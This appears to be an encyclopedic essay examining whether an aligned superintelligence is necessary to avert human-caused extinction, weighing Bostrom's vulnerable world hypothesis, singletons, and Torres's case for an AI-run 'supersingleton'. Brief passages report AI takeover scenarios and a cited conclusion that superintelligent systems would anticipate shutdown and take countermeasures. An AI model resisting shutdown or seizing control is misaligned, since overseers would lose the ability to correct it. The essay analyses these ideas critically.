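# Is an aligned superintelligence needed to prevent human-caused extinction?

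## The claim and the premises it rests on

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Most of the debate about it concerns the danger that such a system would kill its makers. A smaller group of writers has also argued for the necessity claim, which is that humanity will sooner or later cause its own extinction unless an aligned superintelligence, one on humanity's side, prevents it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to this claim in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006, where he wrote that he suspected humanity's alternatives "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

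If the claim is true, a world that bans superintelligence would still risk extinction from other causes every year, until eventually it happened. If the claim is false, people could refuse to build superintelligence without dooming the species, though they might give up a great deal of medical progress and wealth. Some current proposals avoid choosing between building superintelligence and refusing to build it. When the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040, its researchers added that people can slow the technology but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who believes superintelligence is necessary could support that delay, but the case for a permanent ban depends on the claim being false.

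### What the words mean

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or humanity intend, but those intentions can differ. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, count a system as aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, a superintelligence that faithfully serves one dictator is aligned with that dictator, and it might well prevent human extinction.

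Whether that would be a rescue depends on which disaster is meant. Extinction means that no humans remain. Existential catastrophe also includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which an unshakeable world tyranny could cause with billions of people still living. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the category and defined it by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Oddly, a machine that killed every human would itself fit that description.

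Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation" is well below both of these. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets it at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets it that low because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic surveillance or world government, and one well short of extinction would be enough for that. Today, 15 per cent would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, but about 7 billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 2011.

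Reaching this threshold would not by itself mean extinction. Yudkowsky concedes that almost extinct is a long way from extinct, and that nothing automatically reduces a shrunken population to zero. Getting from a billion deaths to eight billion requires a further argument, for instance that such disasters would repeat faster than people could recover. Writers can easily miss this step when they argue that some cheap weapon would make devastation almost certain, restate the result as the destruction of civilization, and then ask who will save humanity from dying out. Bostrom keeps a separate, stricter version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophe, but even he describes civilization as "destroyed" in his informal gloss, where his exact statement has "devastation".

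The last basic term is singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they otherwise differ widely. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour each other and penalize everyone else.

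### Four premises

Nobody can reach the necessity claim in one step. It takes at least these four premises:

1. Persistence premise: the yearly chance of human-caused extinction, from everything except the launch of superintelligence, will not fall far enough by itself.
2. Institutions premise: ordinary institutions, such as governments, treaties and police forces, cannot bring it down.
3. Singleton premise: only a singleton could.
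4. Superintelligence premise: only an aligned superintelligence could create or run a singleton safely and in time.

The yearly chance in the persistence premise is the background extinction rate. Whether this rate falls matters more than how high it is now. At an invented rate of one in a thousand per year that never changes, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically none of lasting a hundred thousand. If the rate starts there but halves every century, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of never destroying itself.

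Yudkowsky defends the persistence premise with an analogy. People who did not age would still eventually die in an accident, and to live a million years they would have to avoid cars, planes and even crossing the street. The human species, he argues, also does not age, but it now has hydrogen bombs and biological weapons laboratories, and "fairly good" safety will not keep it alive for another million years. The analogy shows why a constant risk is fatal in the long run, but it gives no reason to think the risk will stay constant, which is the disputed point.

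He supports the institutions premise with history. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but with close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and he does not think human institutions have ever shown the near-perfect competence the task requires. He later expressed similar doubts about attempts to restrain AI itself. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he said he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

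The persistence and institutions premises imply that humanity is in serious danger, but not that a singleton is the solution, let alone a superintelligent one. That further step needs more support than any other part of the argument.

The singleton premise holds that only a singleton could bring the risk down. Bostrom makes a much weaker claim, that singletons could solve problems, including dangerous arms races, that "may be unsolvable" in a world of many independent powers. His definition of a singleton is also so broad that it is easy to equivocate. The more kinds of world order count as singletons, the easier it is to believe that only a singleton could bring the risk down, and the harder it is to believe that only a superintelligence could create one. A writer who defends the singleton premise with a world republic in mind, and then the superintelligence premise with an all-seeing machine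 in mind, is using "singleton" in two different senses.

Any singleton might also eventually break up. Palladium's essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that any power without outside rivals splits into factions that compete for control of it, and that a superintelligence would too, because its sub-agencies would drift apart. If so, a singleton could not keep the risk down permanently. Either something more decentralized could, and the singleton premise is false, or nothing could, and an aligned superintelligence would not prevent extinction either.

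The superintelligence premise can fail even if the singleton premise is true, because a guardian might not need to be very intelligent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "wise singleton" that is patient, savvy about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents, and asks how capable it would have to be to take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online chapter summary, human-level intelligence would be enough. That conclusion depends mostly on the singleton being wise and having no opponents, and Bostrom's threshold doesn't explain how to achieve either. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed something in between. As Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes it, his "AI Nanny" would have only mildly superhuman intelligence plus surveillance powers, and would hold off both nanotechnology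 disasters and more dangerous AIs until people had solved the safety problems. Yudkowsky's own dilemma is about becoming smarter by any means. He called AI "one road" to that, and expected humanity to take it.

The superintelligence premise includes the words "safely and in time" because a superintelligence built to prevent extinction is itself dangerous. The transition risk is the one-off chance that launching it ends in catastrophe. There may be no second try. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that systems like those described in *Superintelligence* would probably foresee attempts to shut them down and take countermeasures in advance, so checks that start after launch offer little hope. Even a firm believer in the necessity claim might therefore want to wait a long time. If the background extinction rate is low and the transition risk is high but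 shrinking as research proceeds, delaying a century could be safer, although never building a superintelligence would still end badly.

### Rival AIs and everything else

The necessity claim comes in two versions, which writers often treat as one. In the first, a superintelligence built by someone else kills humanity. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a solar system in which one AI after another reaches superhuman ability and sets up its own domain. Most are good, but eventually an aggressor appears, as the ace of spades does if you turn over enough cards, and it consumes everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. He proposed a "Sysop", a single friendly AI that would act as the solar system's operating system, blocking attacks and otherwise not interfering with people. Later writers have discussed a more limited intervention called a pivotal act,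 a single large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

In the other version, humans cause the extinction, using engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, nanotechnology or some invention nobody has thought of yet, and superintelligence's only role is to prevent it.

The two versions of the claim call for different evidence and different remedies. A worldwide ban on superintelligence, if it held, would completely remove the threat in the rival-AI version but do nothing about an engineered plague. Better vaccines and air filters would help against the plague but not against a rival AI. The rival-AI version is also awkward because people need a superintelligence only if other people will build one, so it depends on whether the world can stop them all. The version about other technology has to hold even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, which makes it much more ambitious.

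Superintelligence can worsen the second danger as well as remove it. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic problem is the power such systems would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue. A system that perfectly obeys its user is aligned in one sense of the word, but it would not protect anyone from a user who wants a weapon.

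### Needed, helpful and enough

A locksmith is helpful to someone locked out of a flat, but is not needed if a neighbour has a spare key, and is not enough if the door is also bolted from the inside.

Much of the early writing on friendly superintelligence supports only the claim that it would be helpful, not that it is needed. In 2001, Yudkowsky argued for developing it before nanotechnology because success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. This is a sensible reason to develop AI first if both technologies are coming, but it leaves open whether humanity could survive nanotechnology without the AI. He also thought that trustworthy AIs would calm the world considerably even without a Sysop in charge, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a singleton would be enough.

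*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a sceptic's suggestion that an aligned superintelligence could solve all the other problems, so people need to prepare for alignment now and can leave the rest until later. This suggests that an aligned superintelligence would be enough, which could be true or false whether or not one is needed. For example, one could be needed but not enough if a fatal war broke out before the superintelligence was ready, or if it served the wrong people.

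*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a related argument that is easy to mistake for the necessity claim. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But the paper takes the standpoint of people now alive, who will each die in any case. In a note to an online version, Bostrom explains that he set aside the question of which timing would minimize existential risk. A species can survive indefinitely even though each of its members dies, so the surgery comparison does not settle any question about extinction.

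### Where the claim came from

A version of the claim was in print by 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good opened his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one able to outdo people at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that such a machine could also design better machines, so it would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

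Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build such a machine safely. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a mailing-list message of April 2001, he answered a correspondent who wanted everyone to hold off until they were ready. People who cannot tolerate any existential risk, he wrote, will prefer a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to a flat 20 per cent risk. The gamble they prefer carries a 59.4 per cent chance of disaster, nearly three times as high. The numbers are invented, and his case against holding off depends on the assumption that it would drive the work to secretive rogue groups. Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete, so these texts show only his early views.

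Bostrom's paper on singletons followed in 2005 and is much cooler in tone. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, with no rival states to overtake it and nowhere for its people to flee.

His 2014 book introduced a distinction that the debate has used since. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition, and it builds up with time. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and it generally doesn't grow if the move takes longer. (The philosopher Toby Ord calls this transition risk, according to a footnote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.) The necessity claim is that the state risk of living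 without superintelligence will eventually add up to certain extinction. Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI, and so did not welcome faster computer hardware, according to *Superintelligence 27*, another of the online chapter summaries. Others went further, including Torres (2019), who in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* saw a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence as the only plausible escape from the spread of destructive technology.

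Yudkowsky now wants AI development shut down and puts his hope in making humans more intelligent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that narrowly focused AI can help in the search for longer life without the risk of building a general superintelligence. However, stopping AI development doesn't solve the original problem of human-caused extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that warns against racing to superintelligence, still lists among its open questions how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction.

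## The argument from dangerous inventions

The persistence premise holds that the yearly risk of human-caused extinction will not fall far enough by itself. Its most developed support is the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom explains the hypothesis by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention or idea. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits luck rather than caution for the fact that nobody has drawn one yet, and he notes that people cannot undo an invention once they have made it.

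His main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact about physics so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Physicists found this out only after Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but having to explain why would spread the secret. The American government could ban nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, but students forced out of the field would wonder what the danger was, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities had burned, the police could seize batteries and window panes, but broken glass would still lie everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people flee the cities and live without electricity,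 policed through informants, raids and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make glass.

Perhaps physics could never have been so unkind. If nuclear explosions were that easy, nature would have set them off long ago, and nobody would be here to worry. Chris Anderson of TED put this to Bostrom in an interview, *How civilization could destroy itself*, and got the answer that some things are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why: natural processes try out only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics knows where to look. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere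 and sands made of magnesium, each grain under a thin protective skin. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. They would have no reason to fear one until their chemistry was good enough to start a blaze that might consume everything in its path. (He has not done the detailed calculations.)

### What the hypothesis says

The exact statement contains two conditions. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is the condition of the world today, and it has three features:

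1. Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of people strongly disapprove of it.
2. Limited global governance: no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake.
3. Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

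Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their possible motives. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people today) belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter.

The statement is stricter than the urn picture, because a black ball could sit in the urn forever. In the TED interview, Bostrom said that people who keep inventing will eventually pull out all the balls. Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many to search through. The hypothesis therefore requires that somebody find a fatal invention, not just that one be possible. It would be equally true if the discovery came in ten years or in ten thousand, so it gives no figure for the background extinction rate.

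### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilization. A more destructive technology can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

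Frightened governments could cause a "safe first strike" catastrophe (Type-2a) even without fanatics. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, partly because their missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well, and each side would have known that the other knew it. Bostrom also includes a race to build superintelligence in this category, since a developer who pauses to make its system safe may lose the lead to one who doesn't.

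In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), billions of people each do something slightly harmful. The climate could have been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and ordinary driving and heating would then have raised temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

In a "surprising strangelets" (Type-0) accident, a physics experiment converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but Bostrom thinks a hidden mistake in such a calculation is far more likely than very bad luck. For example, American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the yield. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which even well-coordinated people would have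 gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. Greater intelligence, as opposed to greater power, would help most directly in these cases, because such people lack knowledge rather than discipline.

### Why policing and global governance

The hypothesis allows that a vulnerable world could avoid devastation if it were stabilized. Bostrom considers four ways to do this: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing far more effectively, and governing globally.

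Halting technology altogether would require stopping inventors everywhere, and he considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particular dangerous lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This delays the danger, but it is no solution if attackers still have the advantage when technology is as advanced as it can get.

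Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a black ball would require. Suppose the residual is 1,000 people, and the number required is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the residual to 500 then helps only if the technology requires more than 500 attackers, which has a chance of about 10 per cent on a logarithmic scale. With a residual of a million and six such bands, the chance is about 5 per cent. Motives matter more where only a few governments can do the damage, since a more peaceful attitude in even one or two of them could defuse a standoff.

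Each narrower measure fails against some kind of catastrophic invention. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery, controls on materials fail if the invention needs only common ones such as glass and batteries, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

The remaining options are policing and governance. For policing, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

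Perfect policing at home does not restrain a government that wants to strike first, and it might even make that government stronger in war. Nick Bostrom therefore wants an authority that can bind states, for instance by ordering them all to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspecting the results. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued similarly in a 1945 speech, quoted on LessWrong's page *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that the world had to abolish great wars altogether, not just make war rare. Protection against a germ that could kill billions in one release would require both policing and an authority over states, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens would expose everyone else.

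Bostrom recommends starting with modest steps. In the TED interview, he suggested that four or five facilities could synthesize DNA for the whole world, so that laboratories would send in designs rather than own the machines. But this protects only against dangers that people can already foresee. Surveillance and global governance together would protect against most black balls, including ones nobody has imagined. He also argues that governments may have to build the surveillance system in advance, since a blogger could turn a new biology paper into a recipe for mass murder within days. The evidence is mixed on whether states can cooperate at short notice. They have not eliminated nuclear weapons despite decades of fear, but the Montreal Protocol did deal with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

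### The distance to the necessity claim

Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it isn't. He also does not recommend the Panopticon all things considered, since he sets aside most of the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, including the chance of a permanent tyranny. When Anderson asked how likely doom was, Bostrom called himself a "frightened optimist".

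To get from this hypothesis to the necessity claim, someone would have to add at least four things:

1. The hypothesis is true, and people go on inventing until they reach a black ball.
2. The black ball, or a series of them, kills everyone.
3. No defence arrives in time.
4. Humans cannot build the policing and governance that would contain it, but an aligned superintelligence could.

The second step goes from devastation to extinction. Even Manheim's careful reply to Bostrom, *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, skips this step and describes a vulnerable world as one where some advance "will by default lead to extinction". But "easy nukes" is a poor example of extinction. In that scenario, some people survive, and the wars stop once they can no longer make bombs. The survivors may face the same disaster whenever they rebuild, but humanity would end only if one of these collapses went much further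 than the scenario requires. A germ might kill everyone, and strangelets certainly would.

Bostrom's paper doesn't support the fourth step, and parts of it count against the step. He thinks that a state making full use of existing technology could already handle a considerable share of the cases where mass destruction becomes easy. In his Panopticon, AI only sorts video for human officers and helps check that those officers don't abuse their power. In a later essay, *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe say that effective global governance means a singleton. But they would accept a world government, a sufficiently powerful dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they take no position on which is best.

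Nielsen proposes another alternative to superintelligence, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. It would detect preparations to cause a catastrophe while giving strong guarantees of privacy and liberty. He has not worked out how to build it, but he prefers it to a search for provably safe AI because a safe design doesn't stop bad actors from building an unsafe one, whereas surveillance is more naturally a monopoly.

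Someone who thinks an aligned superintelligence is necessary could answer that no human police force has ever been reliable enough. If one release can kill billions, missing even one plotter in a century is too many. That may be right, but it is an argument about how well institutions can work, and knowing which dangerous inventions are possible wouldn't settle it.

### Is destruction getting easier?

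The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He noted that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poisons, germs or computers, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

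One reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay a weapon's development costs. A more basic objection is that the hypothesis does not predict a trend. In the "easy nukes" world, the damage one person could do would have stayed roughly flat until the week of the discovery. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and his expertise misled him because the bomb did not work like anything he knew.

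But if no trend can count against the hypothesis, it is very hard to test, as Nielsen accepts. An invention that killed everyone would refute the opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but even that wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He thinks people can still judge how plausible the original hypothesis is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons. He implicitly assumed a friendly world for most of his life, and he suspects that many technology enthusiasts still do so without an argument.

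Hanson also fears that unlikely but extreme scenarios lead to bad policy, much as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". Some of these scenarios favour more government and others favour less, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. In his view, Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong governance but treats its disadvantages as already familiar. Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives people a reason to look more kindly on surveillance and global governance than they otherwise would, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This is fair, but Hanson's point still stands, because someone who counts speculative dangers from inventions should also count speculative dangers from the governments that would control those inventions.

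### Looking into the urn

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. A mechanic can fix a car without replacing every part or fitting a sensor to each one, because the mechanic has a rough mental map of what the parts do and which ones tend to fail. Engineers also develop new technologies from old ones by traceable steps, so researchers could map the "tech tree", as designers of strategy games do, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn.

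Bostrom partly agrees. He allows that the balls might have different textures that hint at their colour, and differential technological development depends on such hints. But he points out that assessing a risk reduces it only if someone then acts, and that the assessment can itself spread dangerous knowledge. A good map of all the ways to destroy civilization would be among the most dangerous documents in the world. Nielsen suspects that something like this has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several people to found what became the leading companies. Some dangers also can't be mapped before they are discovered. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, Szilard's contemporaries could have learned this only by doing the physics, which would also have shown them how to make one.

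Ćirković also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He argues that totalitarianism is one important reason people join it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If worldwide surveillance drifted into totalitarianism, it could create more of the people it was supposed to catch. The idea is plausible, but his main case is a fictional character, and he offers no data on what has driven real attackers.

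Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, which limits what deradicalization could achieve. Ćirković answers that even a partial reduction would gain time, and that some attacks probably take a minimum number of people working together. However, Bostrom's estimate also weakens Ćirković's warning about surveillance. If halving the residual changes the risk only slightly, so would doubling it, and a surveillance system that doubled it could still lower the risk overall by stopping most plots.

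### Collapse without a culprit

Manheim argues that civilization could collapse without anyone drawing a black ball, because white and gray balls accumulate. As technologies build on one another, each system depends on more parts. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the whole system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). A system with 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year has about a 63 per cent chance of failing that year.

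Modern farms can all fail together because they all depend on satellites, microchips and remote servers. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and its neighbours could usually help when it got into trouble. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Manheim argues that moderate investment in safety can even make things worse, because if failures become rarer but don't stop, people build much more on a weak system before it fails.

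He acknowledges that he would be wrong about the danger continuing to grow if new technology began to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that backups were cheap, or if engineers learned to spot weak points in advance. Total collapse also requires that people cannot go back to simpler methods, and that failures spread from one system to another or share a cause.

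Manheim offers this as an addition to Bostrom's typology rather than a refutation, and it fits there fairly well. When a company fails, its owners can lose no more than the company, but the damage to everyone else can be much larger, so companies spend too little on resilience, just as they pollute too much. Global governance could help with that, but policing could not, because nobody is plotting the collapse. A superintelligence might be very good at finding weak points, but a civilization that relied on one to run its food and power supplies would have a new single point of failure. Such a collapse could kill a great many people, but Manheim does not describe how it would kill everyone.

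### Defence also advances

Inventions can also protect people, as vaccines do. Bostrom accounts for this by saying that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. For example, the "easy nukes" danger would end if someone found an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. In the TED interview he said that the urn might also hold "golden balls" that protect against black ones, but that he did not know which would come out first. Nielsen adds that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire brigades, building codes and materials that don't burn, and whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems.

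So vaccines, masks and air filters might protect people from an engineered disease without the Panopticon. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a disease they could stop was never a black ball, because a black ball devastates civilization by default. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any real technology will ever be a black ball.

A better reply is that a defence may come too late. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, but a vaccine doesn't protect people until it reaches them, and it has to reach billions. There may be no defence at all against some weapons, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons could be an example. In that case the world would stay vulnerable permanently, as the persistence premise requires.

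The danger may also rise and then fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a burst of very rapid invention to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly "for many years", but acknowledges that technology can also protect people. If defences eventually caught up, the persistence premise would be false, but humanity would still have to survive until then. Bostrom points out that if a technology carries a significant risk every month until defences are ready, delaying its invention by even a month is worthwhile.

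## Whether only a superintelligent singleton could keep the peace

Bostrom's Panopticon would police a vulnerable world with human officers and some software to help them. In a 2019 chapter, the philosopher Phil (now Émile) Torres argued that human policing would fail, because the inventions that make it necessary also weaken the police. This is the most direct statement of the necessity claim, and it has four steps:

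1. Technologies that people can use for good or ill, such as gene editing, are giving small groups the power to attack whole societies.
2. The usual answer is that liberal states should become a little less liberal and watch their citizens on a large scale.
3. The spread of these same powers undermines the state's ability to enforce the law, so large-scale surveillance would depend on a failing state.
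4. The only plausible escape, at least as things look now, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract.

The social contract goes back to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. He argued that people escape a war of all against all by giving up their right to use force to a sovereign, who protects them in return. In the post *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, philosophytorres (2017) called the modern danger "universal unilateralism", where anyone acting alone could harm everyone. A sovereign who can't protect people from this can't keep its side of the contract, so they go back to protecting themselves and Hobbes's war resumes. The post concluded that only a superintelligent singleton could prevent this.

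A reader's summary of the chapter, in *Book Review AI Safety and Security*, calls the proposed ruler an "enlightened despot", which is fair because its subjects could not replace it.

### Who would want to kill everyone?

Very few people would deliberately destroy the world if they could. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagined a world where everyone could reach a doomsday button, and asked who would press one. To do it on purpose, a person would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", willing to die and wanting everyone else to die too. That excludes most states and most terrorists. Torres (2016) pointed out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity.

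The remaining candidates include sects that believe the world must end in order to be saved, ecoterrorists who would remove humans to protect the biosphere, and some extreme negative utilitarians. Negative utilitarians want to minimize total suffering, and a world with nobody in it contains none. Other candidates have private grudges. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 had built 99 improvised explosive devices, and their propane bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if they had gone off. Torres finds it plausible that they would have pressed the button. Perhaps they would have, but they attacked one school, and the idea that they hated the whole species is a guess.

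People who want a catastrophe often want one smaller than human extinction. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorted them by whether they want to kill a large part of the population, destroy civilization, set off worldwide violence, or cause extinction. Many ultimately want only one of these. Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with mail bombs, wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humans to die out.

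Attackers would also need a weapon capable of causing extinction. A commenter on philosophytorres's post quoted Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, who told Congress in 2005 that a microbe able to kill everyone was technically feasible but would be very difficult to make. Others replied that the testimony came before synthetic biology, and that attackers could release several engineered diseases at once.

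Accidents support the first step better, because they don't require a motive. Torres supposes that 500 people out of 10 billion have access to a doomsday button, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent per decade.

On the same numbers, about 50 fatal mistakes would occur per century, so a guardian could miss at most one in 5,000 to keep the risk below 1 per cent a century. This is probably the best reason to want something better than a human police force. However, the estimate of 50 mistakes depends on an invented figure of 1 per cent. If that figure were one in 10,000, the risk would be about 5 per cent per decade with no guardian at all. Engineers can also prevent accidents without a ruler. One commenter suggested connecting every machine that prints DNA to a narrow AI that would block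 the printing of viruses or bacteria. Such an AI would not need to be superintelligent.

### Surveillance by a failing state

*Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*, a podcast interview, discusses two remedies less drastic than superintelligence. People could stop creating dangerous technologies, or governments could watch everyone. Torres argues that the surveillance would have to be asymmetrical, with the authorities able to watch citizens but not the reverse. The novelist David Brin has instead proposed a transparent society in which everyone can watch everyone else. That would protect better against tyranny, but plotters could use it to see where the police were looking.

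Either version would produce many false alarms. Bostrom's figure for the number of people whom no punishment would deter is about 8,000. A screening system that classified 99.9 per cent of people correctly would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. The police would have to detain millions of innocent people or let almost every suspect go. A superintelligence might do better, but only if there is evidence to find. Torres warns that some people will become dangerous only after the weapons are within reach, and until they form a plan there is none to detect.

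The argument depends most on the third step, which requires new technology to help attackers more than it helps the police. Otherwise, the surveillance might work well enough. New technology could favor attackers, but cameras, DNA sequencing and software that searches through recordings are getting cheaper too, and states can buy far more of them than a small group can. The existence of dangerous dual-use technology doesn't settle which side gains more.

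The step also creates a problem for the conclusion, because states too weak to enforce the law are also too weak to guard a superintelligence project for years while its builders make it safe. The builders would have to finish while states still work reasonably well, and those states could try other remedies in the meantime.

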